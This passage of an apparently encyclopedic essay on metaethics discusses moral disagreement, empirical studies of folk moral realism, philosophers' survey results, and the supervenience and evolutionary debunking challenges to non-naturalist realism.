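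Plunkett and Sundell accept that people who argue about the most basic normative words may have to mean the same thing by them, since we cannot state a dispute about how we should use "should" without using the word. They add that nobody has settled which normative words are basic. A value-based account could therefore explain disputes about "wrong" as negotiations over how to use the word, but only if the parties already share a word such as "ought" whose meaning does not change with their values. This helps philosophers who base only wrongness on values much more than those who base everything normative on them.

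Khoo and Knobe's own explanation faces the same difficulty. They think someone who calls an act wrong proposes a norm for everyone in the conversation to accept, and that people disagree when their proposals are incompatible. Björkholm objects that a dispute about which norm to accept is another normative dispute, so we would have to explain that one too.

The American philosopher John MacFarlane, whose fullest account appeared in 2014, restores the contradiction between the two claims. On a view like his, "The games are wrong" does not refer to anyone's values, so the visitor asserts exactly what the organiser denies. Whether the claim is true depends on the values of the person judging it, whom MacFarlane calls the assessor. The visitor's claim is true and the organiser's false by her values, and the reverse holds by his, but no assessor can consistently call both claims true.

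If the visitor drinks the drugged water and comes to love the games, her earlier claim remains true on a subjectivist account. On the assessor-based view she should take it back, since she now judges it by her new values. People do take back such claims. A man who used to enjoy bullfights and now finds them cruel will say that he was wrong about them, rather than that he used to speak truly about his old values.

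This is the closest a value-based account comes to the realist's description of the dispute. If Khoo and Knobe are right, it may come too close, because it makes the two sides contradict each other even when one of them is an extraterrestrial. It also gives the visitor less than she might hope, because the organiser can agree that what he says is false by her values. He already knew that her values condemn the games. Each is equally entitled to call the other mistaken, but neither has missed a fact.

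Björkholm proposes that the visitor and the organiser disagree because they are trying to answer the same question. Some linguists describe a conversation partly by the questions that the speakers have agreed to settle. If the question is whether Ukraine won the Eurovision Song Contest, everyone knows what a "yes" or a "no" would mean. If two people argue about whether Jim is tall but have different comparisons in mind, they are answering different questions without realising it, and the dispute ends when they find out.

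The visitor and the organiser know that they apply different standards, yet they keep discussing whether the games are wrong. Björkholm calls their question opaque because the word "wrong" is only a placeholder in it. "Yes" covers the answer that the games violate the visitor's standard, the answer that they violate the organiser's, and similar answers for other standards. "No" covers the corresponding denials. Each speaker offers one of these as a complete answer, and neither accepts that the other's answer settles the question. They therefore disagree about the games, rather than about the word "wrong", even though both answers may be true.

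It is less clear why the visitor and the organiser should look for a single answer if each can have a true one. Björkholm replies that people ask what is wrong in order to settle the larger question of what to do, and the arena will either open tomorrow or stay closed. On her account, speakers answer that question by committing themselves to actions, like adding items to a to-do list. But then the pressure to agree comes from a clash between the visitor's commitments and the organiser's, so we still need to know when two people's commitments conflict. She also has to say that two realists who argue about the games have misunderstood their own question, because they think it has one correct answer and on her view it has none.

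### Barring the word

Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a test for whether people are arguing only about a word. We bar them from using the word and see whether they can find another disagreement whose resolution would help to settle the original dispute. The dispute was not merely verbal if they can, and probably was if they can't. The quarrel about whether an unheard falling tree makes a sound is probably merely verbal by this test, because without the word "sound" the two sides have nothing left to disagree about. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, says the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over.

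The dispute between the visitor and the organiser who announced rival definitions of "wrong" also fails the test, as long as both care only about describing the games correctly. But if the visitor also says that the organisers *ought* to stop the games, and the organiser denies it, their dispute passes the test because they still disagree after giving up the word "wrong".

A subjectivist will say that "ought" is no better, since it also refers to the speaker's values. If we forbid that word too, along with "should", "reason", "bad" and every other normative term, the visitor and the organiser agree about everything they can still put into words. They agree about the wounds, the fear, and even the fact that she wants the games to stop and he wants them to continue. By the test, they now seem to have been arguing about words.

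Chalmers allows, however, that people may fail to restate a real dispute because the language has no other words for it. He argues that the study of verbal disputes supports the existence of a special kind of primitive concept that we cannot explain in simpler terms, and "ought" is a natural candidate. Will Sawin, who complained that Muehlhauser's definitions leave out the last step in deciding what to do, could say that we have forbidden the only words that can express that step. So the test shows that the dispute is about more than the word "wrong", but it cannot show whether the visitor and the organiser have different beliefs about what people ought to do or only want different things.

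They may also have good reason to refuse the test. Chalmers accepts in *Verbal Disputes* that what we count as falling under a word sometimes matters in practice. Plunkett and Sundell add that a public speaker usually can't replace a word with a careful paraphrase without losing the attitudes her listeners attach to it. The visitor would tell the crowd nothing new by saying only that the games cause terror, but if she persuaded them to call the games wrong, some of them might go home.

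## What people mean by "wrong" and what philosophers believe

When the visitor tells the crowd that the games are wrong, she might mean that they would be wrong whatever anyone valued, or she might mean something weaker. Many philosophers have assumed that ordinary speakers mean the stronger claim, and some base an argument for moral realism on that assumption. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, quote David McNaughton, who held that we should presume things to be as we experience them, and that we experience moral value as independent of our beliefs and feelings. If he is right, the burden of proof is on opponents of realism, and realists need only answer their arguments. Since the early 2000s, several psychologists have tried to test whether people do experience morality this way.

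### Facts, tastes and bank robbery

In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about facts, morality, social conventions and tastes. One moral statement was that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad, and one statement about taste was that Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton. The students rated how strongly they agreed with each statement and said whether it was true, false or an opinion.

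The experimenter then chose five statements that each student felt strongly about, and told the student that someone else had disagreed. The student had to say whether the other person was surely mistaken or whether it was possible that neither of them was. Someone who called a statement true (or false) and the other person mistaken scored 3. Someone who called it an opinion and thought that neither need be mistaken scored 1, and mixed answers scored 2. In a second experiment, 76 students, five of them from a theological seminary, said whether there could be a correct answer about each statement, instead of calling it true, false or an opinion. The average scores were:

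| Kind of statement | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Morality | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Convention | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | 1.34 | 1.43 |

In the second experiment, the gap between moral and factual claims was not statistically significant. This seems to support the view that people are natural realists, but the students treated some moral claims very differently from others. In the first experiment, 68 per cent called it true that opening fire on a crowded street is wrong. Only 2 per cent called a statement about the permissibility of abortion true, though on average the students mildly agreed with it. Of the 50 students, 13 put all eight moral statements in the same category.

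Calling a statement true is also weak evidence that someone thinks it holds independently of what people value. In the same experiment, 86 per cent called a statement about driving on the left true, though drivers know that a country can choose its side of the road. Religious belief may also explain some of the students' objectivity. Those who based their ethics on a divine being scored higher, but someone who thinks an act is wrong because God forbids it is making its wrongness depend on God's stance, even if no human holds that stance.

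### Disagreeing with tribesmen and aliens

Goodwin and Darley's students disagreed with people much like themselves. *Folk Moral Relativism* (Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, 2011) varied who held the opposing view. It used two cases: Dylan's stabbing, which Khoo and Knobe later borrowed, and one in which a man called Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive. A classmate of the participant thinks the act is wrong. A second judge thinks it is permissible, and is either a fellow student, a member of an Amazonian warrior tribe, or an extraterrestrial whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

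The participants, 223 students at Baruch College in New York, rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that at least one judge must be wrong. The averages were 5.4 for the fellow student, 4.4 for the tribesman and 3.2 for the extraterrestrial. Ratings by 151 students in Singapore followed the same pattern. When 61 students at the College of Charleston considered all three judges together, their ratings still differed, so they apparently did not consider the difference a mistake.

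Students were less relativist about facts than about morality. In a further experiment at Duke University, 88 students considered only the tribesman. The average was 5.5 when he believed that pasta grows on trees or that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter. It was 3.3 when he saw nothing wrong with robbing the Red Cross to pay for a holiday, or with breaking a promise to take a sick child to hospital. Sarkissian and colleagues compare the moral judgements to the claim that January is a winter month, which people qualify once they think of Australia.

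The comparison fails if participants assumed that the tribesman and the alien had misunderstood the act. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, repeated the experiment with 615 American adults and got similar averages (5.8, 4.9 and 4.3). They also asked participants what they had assumed about the second judge. The more foreign the judge, the less participants assumed he knew that the victim did not want to be hurt, and those who doubted that he knew this were less inclined to say that somebody must be mistaken. They may have imagined, for example, that he thought the stabbing was a ritual the victim had agreed to. These assumptions cannot be the whole explanation, because the judge's foreignness still lowered the ratings after Sousa and colleagues controlled for them.

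They then removed the ambiguity in a new version with 244 people, in which the victim was "innocent" and stabbed "against their will", or the murdered child was healthy. Participants could say that only the judge who condemned the act was correct, that both judges were correct, or that there was no truth of the matter. The share who chose the first answer was 82 per cent when the other judge was American, 74 per cent when he was a tribesman and 53 per cent when he was an alien who could not feel pain. In another experiment, 70 per cent chose it for such an alien when the description added that he understood that human beings find being stabbed painful and undesirable.

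In these two experiments the stabber or killer was always an American. A relativist who judges people by the norms of their own society could therefore agree that only the condemning judge was correct. In the last experiment, with 254 people, the act took place in the tribe, whose customs permitted it. An outsider said that the act was inherently wrong, independent of any cultural norms, and participants said whether he was correct. When a father suffocated a healthy child because of its looks, 92 per cent agreed with the outsider, compared with 37 per cent when the child was dying of a contagious disease. When an elder stabbed a young man's arm against his will to show his power, 81 per cent agreed, compared with 43 per cent when the stabbing was a rite of passage.

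Sousa and colleagues conclude that people treat a harmful act as objectively wrong when they think it unjust. This is plausible, and it counts against the idea that most people become relativists as soon as they think about foreigners, but it doesn't show that they are realists. Sousa and colleagues think that no subjectivist could agree with the outsider in the last experiment, but a subjectivist who thinks that wrongness depends on her own values can agree that the killing is wrong whatever the tribe's norms are. So can someone who accepts Firth's ideal observer theory. The experiment separates people who defer to the local culture from people who don't, and most accounts that base wrongness on values agree with realism in not deferring to it.

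### Whether people understand the question

Sousa and colleagues suspected that participants misread one kind of case. Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, think most untrained people misread the questions altogether. They say their own students often confuse these positions even after weeks of teaching, so a paragraph in a questionnaire is unlikely to teach participants the difference. A participant who hears that someone else approves of robbing a bank will look for an everyday explanation before she thinks about whether moral truth depends on minds.

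To check this, Bush and Moss reread the explanations that Goodwin and Darley's students had written. Goodwin and Darley had excluded only seven of 102 answers for not treating the disagreement as genuinely moral. Bush and Moss coded 100 of the answers and judged that only 41 per cent clearly put the disagreement down to a difference in moral attitudes. Another 44 per cent put it down to something else, often to special circumstances that the student assumed the other person had in mind, and 15 per cent were unclear.

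They also cite a finding by Beebe, who reviews the difficulties in *The Empirical Study of Folk Metaethics* (2015). He asked Americans about two people who disagree over whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his twenty-first birthday, and 45 per cent said that both could be correct. Presumably they meant that nobody knows, so either person might be right, since hardly any of them can have thought that Caesar drank the wine relative to one standard but not another. Someone who says that both sides could be correct about euthanasia may likewise be a realist who is unsure of the answer.

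The word "objective" does not help to clarify what people mean, because few seem to take it to mean independent of minds. Bush and Moss asked 57 Americans to explain what it means to say that moral truth is objective. After two coders discussed the answers, one found three that clearly meant independence from minds and the other found none. About 40 per cent of the participants said something close to the opposite, for example that moral truth is objective because everybody has different views about it.

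One remedy is to teach people the distinctions first. *How to Measure Moral Realism* (Pölzler 2018) collected ten worries about the earlier studies, and Pölzler and Wright designed a new study to address as many of these as they could. They explained to participants the difference between judging an act and making a claim about the nature of morality, then tested them on it. They recruited 172 people, some online and some at the College of Charleston, and excluded 55 who had hurried, failed checks on attention or understanding, or copied explanations from the internet.

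The remaining 117 answered general questions about morality, such as whether moral facts are more like discoveries, divine commandments, cultural inventions, individual inventions or illusions. They also interpreted disagreements about up to ten particular statements, considering only those they classed as moral. On average, 77 per cent of the general answers and 89 per cent of the answers about particular statements were anti-realist. Half of the participants were consistently anti-realist, and nobody was consistently realist. The most popular options made moral truth depend on the beliefs of one's culture or on one's own. Pölzler and Wright call this mixture anti-realist pluralism.

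Much of the difference from earlier results comes from how Pölzler and Wright counted cultural relativists. A cultural relativist thinks that when two members of the *same* culture disagree, one of them must be wrong, so earlier researchers classed cultural relativists as realists. Pölzler and Wright added a follow-up question about people from different cultures. When they rescored the particular cases without that question, the realist share rose from 11 to 40 per cent.

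Only 2 per cent of answers about racial discrimination in hiring in Pölzler and Wright's study were realist, while in Goodwin and Darley's second experiment 79 per cent of students said there could be a correct answer about racial discrimination. A gap this large is more likely to come from the questions than from a change in the population. Pölzler and Wright offered more anti-realist options than realist ones, which they admit could bias the result. The options that tied wrongness to human attitudes concerned what a person or a culture currently *believes*, so none of them corresponded to Smith's fully rational advisers or Lewis's ideal conditions. Some participants also still seem to have answered a question about where moral opinions come from. One, whom they quote as representative, wrote that "senses of morality come from several sources", such as culture and personal experience, which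 a realist can accept.

Bush and Moss object that training replaces people's actual opinions with those they would have after a short course in philosophy. Pölzler and Wright reply that without some instruction people may have no definite view to measure. If they are right, realists could hardly appeal to what everybody already thinks. But Pölzler and Wright's results would then describe a view that participants formed while answering the questionnaire, which seems a weak basis for a presumption in favour of anti-realism.

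People may also have social reasons for their answers. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, propose that someone who says a moral question has no objective answer is showing that she will tolerate disagreement about it. In their experiments, participants thought relativists were more tolerant, more empathetic and of better moral character than objectivists, but less serious about morality. Participants who were asked to impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them changed their answers to suit that person. But their answers did not change when they were only told that such a person would evaluate them. The proposal would explain why people sound like relativists about a remote tribe and like objectivists about a murderer at home, but so far there is little evidence that a wish to seem tolerant affects people's answers when nobody has asked them to make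 an impression.

### What philosophers say

Professional philosophers at least know what the question means. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report the results of *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, which covered 1,785 English-speaking philosophers around the world. About 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 26 per cent moral anti-realism. A separate question offered five positions:

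| Position | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 32% |
| Non-naturalism | 27% |
| Constructivism | 21% |
| Expressivism | 11% |
| Error theory | 5% |

Realism is therefore the majority view, but more of its supporters are naturalists than non-naturalists. Only about a quarter of philosophers favour the view that wrongness is both independent of values and irreducible. About a fifth chose constructivism, the only one of the five positions that plainly makes wrongness depend on values. Someone who follows Lewis in reducing value to facts about our psychology might have chosen naturalist realism or none of the five. The first question is harder to interpret, because some philosophers use "moral realism" more broadly than others.

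These figures are useful to anyone who has heard that philosophers abandoned objective morality long ago, but they are weak evidence about wrongness itself. The respondents had mostly encountered the same arguments, so it is better to examine those arguments than to count the people they persuaded.

### Meaning, belief and existence

Even a perfect questionnaire would directly show only what people believe about morality, which may differ from what they mean by "wrong", just as people once had false beliefs about water but still referred to H2O. A student who says that morality is a cultural invention may still treat it as something more when she condemns a man for killing his child. David Brink, a realist whom Pölzler and Wright quote, says that his appeal to common sense was never "a prediction about the likely results of a Gallup poll". He was appealing to what moral thought and practice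 presuppose. This is a fair reply, but Brink still needs some other evidence of what they presuppose. How people use the word is probably better evidence than their theories about it, which is a reason to give more weight to Sousa and colleagues' cases than to Pölzler and Wright's metaphors.

If researchers established that ordinary speakers use "wrong" to mean something independent of what anyone values, the finding would fit the views of naturalists, non-naturalists and error theorists, who think ordinary talk assumes a property that no act has. It would count against any value-based account that claims to give the ordinary meaning of "wrong", but not against one that recommends a better use for the word.

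If people turned out not to mean anything objective by "wrong", error theory would be weakened most, because people cannot be mistaken in a commitment they never made. Realists would lose McNaughton's presumption in their favor, but if Kahane is right they could keep their theory. Enoch's argument that deliberation requires objective reasons would be unaffected unless people's answers also showed that they deliberate without such reasons.

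The word "wrong" also doesn't have to mean the same thing every time someone uses it. If Goodwin and Darley's students meant what their answers suggest, many of them consider it a fact that shooting into a crowd is wrong but an opinion that abortion is permissible. An error theory could then be true of what a student says about the shooting and false of what the same student says about abortion.

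## How a value-independent wrongness could be known and tied to natural facts

Suppose that the visitor does mean something independent of anyone's values when she calls the games wrong, and that the killings have the property she means. If that property is not natural, non-naturalists have to explain why killings like these always have it and how she detected it. Many philosophers reject non-naturalism because they think it cannot explain either.

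### No moral difference without another difference

If a second arena matched the first in every detail, down to what everyone there felt and believed, it seems impossible that the killing could be wrong in one and innocent in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* makes the same point with a bank manager who embezzles a client's money. If a second embezzlement were exactly like the first, including the sum, the client's trust and all the consequences, it could not be right when the first was wrong. Philosophers say that moral properties supervene on others. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the idea first appeared in ethics, and it means that duplicating the base facts would also duplicate whatever supervenes on them.

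Väyrynen (2016), in *The Supervenience Challenge to Non-Naturalism*, writes the principle as a formula:

> □ (∀F in α)(∀x) [Fx → (∃G in β)(Gx & □ (∀y)(Gy → Fy))]

Here α is the family of moral properties, β is the family of base properties, and □ means "necessarily". The formula means that, necessarily, if anything x has a moral property F, then x has some base property G such that, necessarily, anything that has G has F. In the arena, F is wrongness and G is a very long description of the killing. Any act that fits the description is wrong, whether it happens or is merely possible.

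The second □ requires the same description to go with the same moral verdict in every possible world, meaning every complete way things might have been. Without it, the formula would require a regular pattern only within each world, so right acts could be the ones that maximise happiness in one world and the ones that obey Kant's categorical imperative in another.

The principle does not identify G or imply that G explains F. McPherson (2011), in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, notes that the principle would even allow the moral significance of the Rwandan genocide to depend on the position of an atom on Mars. Deciding what belongs in β without taking sides is harder. A naturalist would include only natural properties, while a theist would add what God wishes. McPherson counts every property as a base property except the irreducible moral properties that non-naturalists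 believe in and any property that can't be defined without mentioning one. Naturalists then satisfy the principle automatically, because on their view wrongness is itself a base property, so it cannot vary without a base property varying. Error theorists also satisfy it, because they think nothing has moral properties, which leaves only non-naturalists with something to explain.

### Why the link looks like a coincidence

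Simon Blackburn first made supervenience a well-known objection to realism. He thought anyone who understands moral words must accept that natural facts settle the moral ones, but need not accept any particular view about which facts settle what, and he found this combination puzzling. His expressivism explains it easily. On his view, we use moral talk to recommend acts on the basis of their features, and someone who condemned one arena while approving of its exact duplicate would not be doing that. Väyrynen thinks Blackburn was wrong to aim the argument at all realists, since naturalists can explain supervenience. McPherson doubts that there is a puzzle about speakers. He suggests we accept the general principle because we have considered clear cases such as genocide and cannot think of an exception.

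McPherson's own argument is about properties and not about what speakers must accept. It has three premises:

1. Moral properties supervene on base properties.
2. Non-naturalists have to accept this as a brute necessary connection, one with no explanation, between properties of wholly distinct kinds.
3. Accepting brute connections of this sort counts significantly against a theory.

The third premise is a cautious version of a principle that philosophers trace to Hume, that there are no necessary connections between distinct things. We can usually explain a necessity by showing that the things involved are not really distinct. In *The Price of Supervenience*, Schroeder (2013) observes that nothing can be a red square without being red, because being red is part of being a red square. Someone who identifies wrongness with inflicting needless suffering can explain the connection between the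 two arenas in the same way. The non-naturalist cannot appeal to such an identity. Her view is like saying that coins tossed in two unconnected rooms must land the same way up on every possible toss.

Schroeder thinks the problem arises even without the general principle, as long as there is one necessary link between the moral and the non-moral. He is as sure as he is of anything that Carol Schroeder's being his mother is not a reason for him to torture her. He finds it absurd that this could have been false while every non-moral fact stayed the same.

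### Moral laws, essences and other people's debts

Some non-naturalists reply that supervenience is part of our moral concepts, so anyone who denied it would be confused. Väyrynen compares this to saying that magnets attract iron by definition. Even if that were the definition of a magnet, we would still want to know how magnets attract iron.

A better reply is that basic moral laws connect the natural facts to the moral ones. Scanlon points out that the sharp edge of a piece of metal is a reason not to press my hand against it. Whether I have this reason depends on whether the metal is sharp, but even if the metal is blunt, it is true that I would have the reason if it were sharp. Scanlon thinks that such truths are necessary. Schroeder, who finds a similar idea in the eighteenth-century philosopher Richard Price, compares them to arithmetic. "Two and two make four, and there are at least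 five planets" could have been false, but only if there had been fewer planets, because the arithmetic could not have been different. Similarly, if it is a necessary law that killing for sport is wrong, the arena killings could have been innocent only if something else about them had been different.

Schroeder does not believe in irreducible moral facts, but offers this as the best defence he can construct for people who do. It should satisfy a critic who asks how two separate things could vary together, since on this account the laws never vary, but it will not satisfy one who thinks that every necessity needs an explanation. Väyrynen asks why these laws hold rather than others, and why they hold necessarily, and finds no answer in Scanlon.

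Gideon Rosen gives up part of the principle instead. He thinks that the moral laws would hold however the natural facts changed, but that they are not necessary in the strictest sense, just as many philosophers think that the laws of nature could have been different. There could then be a world exactly like ours in every non-moral respect where the correct moral theory is that people must always do the most good. In that world, Väyrynen's readers would be acting wrongly, because they could be volunteering for Oxfam instead of reading his paper. Väyrynen reports James Dreier's objection that people in that world would have the same moral beliefs as we do, so it would be only luck that the love with which we raise our children is good and not monstrous.

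Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau explain supervenience by appeal to essences, as they do the wrongness of killing for sport. They think it is part of the essence of any moral property that non-moral facts fully account for each case of it, in a way that would hold for anything else with the same non-moral features. They think essences need no further explanation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on non-naturalism gives a critic's reply. Suppose that what makes an act morally required, by the essence of being required, is that it maximises pleasure. The critic asks why there couldn't be a property just like being required, except that an act has it because it treats humanity as an end in itself. Nobody thinks there could be a property just like being a triangle except for the three sides, but the nature of being required is much less obvious.

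Stephanie Leary proposes that there are hybrid properties, whose essences connect natural facts to normative ones. For example, it might be part of the essence of pain both that anyone whose C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre) are firing is in pain and that painful experiences are bad. Pain would then link a state of the nerves to badness, with neither half of the link left unexplained. Toppinen (2017), in *Essentially grounded non-naturalism and normative supervenience*, doubts that there are any such properties. Some people believe that a terrible criminal's pain makes the world better. They may be mistaken, but they know what pain feels like and could know all the neuroscience, so it is hard to see what they have missed about the nature of pain. Leary also offers promising as an example, but someone who thinks we should keep a promise only when it does some good can still understand what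 a promise is. Toppinen adds that Leary needs hybrid properties to cover every way in which anything could be good or bad, or supervenience will have exceptions.

Non-naturalists can also reply that everyone has similar connections to explain. Whether something is a chair supervenes on how its particles are arranged, but hardly anyone expects to define "chair" in terms of particles. Nothing can be crimson without being red, although being crimson does not seem to consist of being red plus something else. Some of their opponents, such as the Cornell realists, also have to explain why the moral properties they consider irreducible never vary independently of other natural properties.

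The comparison reduces the difficulty but does not remove it. We have a rough idea of how an arrangement of particles holds a person up, and crimson is a way of being red. If inflicting terror for fun were a way of being wrong in the same sense, wrongness would not be as different from natural properties as Enoch thinks it is. Supervenience therefore still counts against non-naturalism, though under McPherson's third premise a theory's other merits could outweigh this problem.

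### The proton and the burning cat

Harman raised the problem of knowledge in his 1977 book by contrasting two observations. A physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber, a tank of vapour in which charged particles leave visible tracks, and judges that a proton has gone by. The best explanation of her judgement includes a proton. If you turn a corner, see some children set fire to a cat and judge that they are doing wrong, we can explain your judgement by your eyesight, your upbringing and your feelings about cats. Adding that the act really was wrong does not seem to improve the explanation. If we should believe only in what the best explanations of our experience require, we have reason to believe in protons but not in wrongness.

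Nicholas Sturgeon thought that Hitler's depravity helps to explain what he did. He argued similarly that the oppressiveness of American slavery helps to explain why the movement against it grew between the Revolution and the Civil War. Most non-naturalists cannot use this reply, because they think that moral properties cause nothing. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord replies instead that Harman relies on the idea of the *best* explanation, which is itself evaluative. Explaining our observations does not seem to require a property of being a good explanation, so Harman's principle might imply that we should not believe in the standard it uses. An opponent could answer that good explanations are just those with certain natural features, such as simplicity and success in prediction.

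Even if Harman is right, he has removed only one source of support for moral beliefs and has not shown that they are likely to be false. Enoch accepts Harman's point about explanation but defends wrongness on other grounds. Street's argument is more threatening, because she thinks that if there are moral truths independent of our attitudes, we have probably got most of them wrong.

### Street's dilemma

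Street starts from the view that natural selection has strongly shaped our values. Almost everyone thinks that being treated well by someone is a reason to treat that person well in return, rather than to harm them, and selection would have favoured creatures inclined to think this way. Had we evolved more like lions, our considered moral judgements would presumably have been very different. Males might often feel called upon to kill offspring that were not their own, and females might not hold it against them. Street admits that the details are speculative, but her argument needs only the general picture.

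Street then asks the realist whether this influence has any relation to the independent moral truths. She compares the possibility that it has none to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might arrive, but only by luck.

If whatever shaped our moral beliefs had no connection with the truth, we would need luck to get most of them right. Suppose there are twenty independent yes-or-no moral questions and each of our answers has an even chance of being right. The chance that all twenty are right is 1 in 1,048,576, and the chance that at least fifteen are right is about 2 per cent. Real moral questions are not independent, since someone who is right about killing people for sport is probably also right about maiming them for sport. This makes long runs of correct answers more likely, but also long runs of wrong ones.

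A realist might hope that careful thought has corrected any distortion that natural selection introduced into our values. Street replies that when we reflect on our values, we always test some of them against others. If selection distorted all of them, the values we use to correct the others are distorted too.

If selection and moral truths are related, Street thinks the realist must hold that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise those truths. She calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis with a better rival. On the rival hypothesis, moral judgements helped our ancestors by linking circumstances to useful responses, like the mechanism that closes a Venus flytrap on an insect. Parents who thought they should look after their children did so, and therefore left more descendants, whether or not the thought was true. This explanation is simpler because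 it leaves out moral truths. It is also clearer, because we know why noticing a predator helps, but not why noticing an irreducible moral truth would. And it explains more, such as why people so often favour their own group, a tendency that many of us now think mistaken.

The last point is weaker than the others, because an ability can track the truth imperfectly. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that none of the three main objections to tracking succeeds. But a defender still has to explain how grasping a non-natural truth could have helped anyone survive.

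People can do astrophysics even though selection did not favour our ancestors for skill at it, and moral insight may likewise be a by-product of some other ability, such as general reasoning. Street answers that an ability specialised enough to detect independent moral truths is no more likely than the eye to have arisen by accident. If the other ability already let our ancestors detect moral truths, the realist has to explain how that ability evolved. The comparison with astrophysics is also inexact, because astronomers can check their reasoning against observations, while moral reasoning starts from the convictions that Street questions.

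Naturalists seem to be in a better position, since selection could easily have given us the ability to notice suffering. But a naturalist who identifies wrongness with inflicting needless suffering also has to know that the identity holds. Street points out that we can learn this only by relying on our convictions about particular cases, which selection has also influenced. If the identity holds whatever anyone's attitudes are, the naturalist has to explain why those convictions would lead us to the right identity. Naturalism therefore solves the problem of supervenience more completely than it solves the problem of knowledge.

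Street says that a cultural explanation of our values would raise the same dilemma as a Darwinian one if it made no mention of moral truths. Bedke argued in 2009 that non-naturalists face a "cosmic coincidence" that likewise doesn't depend on evolution. Our intuitions are events in the natural world with natural causes, so if moral facts cause nothing, it would be remarkable for our intuitions to agree with them.

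### The third factor

Enoch denies that agreement between our moral beliefs and the moral truths would be luck. Two clocks can agree although neither affects the other, because the same person set them both. He suggests that survival, or something closely related to it, similarly connects our beliefs to the truths. Selection pushed our ancestors towards beliefs that helped them survive. If survival is also at least somewhat good, those beliefs will often be true, even though the moral truths never influenced anyone. Enoch calls this a pre-established harmony, but philosophers usually call it a third-factor explanation, because something other than the beliefs and the truths connects the two.

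The one-in-a-million chance of answering all twenty questions correctly assumed that whatever shaped our answers had no connection with the truth. If we tend to approve of what helps people to survive, and what helps people to survive tends to be good, each answer has a better than even chance of being right. Our judgments also need not match the truth perfectly from the start. Selection might have given us fairly good starting points, which we could then improve by reflection, for instance by removing a bias towards our own group.

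Skarsaune defends realism with a related argument. He supposes first that a certain normative claim is true and then that it is false, and argues that in each case the realist can accept one side of Street's dilemma. He concludes that the dilemma adds nothing to the worries about knowledge that realists already had.

Street objects in later work that a third-factor reply is circular. Enoch can assume that survival is good only if we can trust our beliefs about what is good, and selection would have made us believe that survival is good whether or not it is. Street compares the realist to someone who insists that he has won the New York Lottery but can give no reason that doesn't already assume he won. Countless sets of values are coherent, and the people who hold each set could say that theirs is the one that matches the truth.

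An arena organiser can use Enoch's method. He says that honouring the ancestors is good, and that his upbringing made him approve of whatever honours them. He concludes that his moral beliefs tend to be true, and not by luck.

Enoch can answer, as he did about explanation, that every defence of a basic source of belief is circular in this way. We cannot show that our eyes are reliable without eventually using them. Katia Vavova adds that Street cannot set aside all our moral beliefs and still conclude that selection led us astray, because we would need some idea of the moral truth to tell that we had missed it. This seems right as a reply to the claim that our moral beliefs are probably false. If we assume nothing about morality, we cannot calculate how likely they are to be true, and Street's lottery depends on treating the various sets of values as roughly equally likely to be correct.

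But we can discover by looking that our eyes are unreliable. People learn they are short-sighted or colour-blind by comparing what they see with what others see and with what they can touch. The third-factor method is a much weaker test. It would expose a bias that conflicts with the rest of someone's values, but almost any consistent set of values that includes approval of whatever produced it would pass. Enoch has therefore explained how our moral beliefs *could* be true without luck, but he has not given the visitor a reason to trust her values over the organiser's.

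### The comparison with mathematics

Numbers don't cause anything either, yet most people think that mathematicians know a great deal. If a lack of causal contact with numbers does not discredit mathematics, it is hard to see why a lack of causal contact with wrongness should discredit ethics.

Harman thought mathematics differs from morality because physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe but never seem to need moral principles. Joyce thought evolution makes the difference clearer. Someone chased by three lions who sees two give up needs to work out how many are left. The arithmetic has to be true for this skill to be useful, so the explanation of why we believe it includes its truth. Clarke-Doane (2012), in *Morality and mathematics*, challenges this contrast. Someone running from lions needs to be right about lions, for example that if there is one behind this bush and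 a different one behind that bush, there are two behind the bushes. This can be stated in pure logic without referring to numbers, and it would be true even if numbers did not exist. So if numbers are objects that exist independently of us, evolution does not explain why anyone would have true beliefs about them.

Clarke-Doane later wrote a book with the same main title (2020), and he summarises its argument in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024). He concludes that our mathematical beliefs are no more self-evident, provable or supported by experience than our moral ones. Mathematicians prove theorems from axioms, but they have to accept some axioms without proof and have disagreed about some of these, such as the axiom of choice. He thinks anyone who rejects moral realism because we could not know moral truths should reject mathematical realism for the same reason.

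Rejecting mathematical objects is hard for the many philosophers who believe only in the world that science describes, because that world is full of mathematics. Clarke-Doane mentions the physicist Sean Carroll, who thinks the most basic thing in reality is a vector rotating in an abstract mathematical space. It would be strange to believe this without believing in vectors. A moral realist who rejects numbers because nobody could detect them would have to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to wrongness.

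If the basic truths of ethics and arithmetic are necessary, they could not have been different. If selection was also bound to make creatures like us care for their children and count correctly, our beliefs could not easily have been different either. Clarke-Doane has used this point elsewhere to ask in what sense we could easily have been mistaken. Street can reply that creatures more like lions might have evolved instead, and that a belief we were bound to hold can still be false.

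Clarke-Doane nevertheless thinks that someone can accept mathematical realism and reject moral realism, because one explanation of mathematical knowledge does not work for ethics. Euclid's parallel postulate implies that through a point not on a line there is exactly one parallel to that line. This is true in Euclid's geometry and false in others, and as pure mathematics they are equally good. If reality contains enough mathematical structures to make every consistent system true of something, mathematicians don't need luck to reach true beliefs, because any consistent system they adopt will describe some structure.

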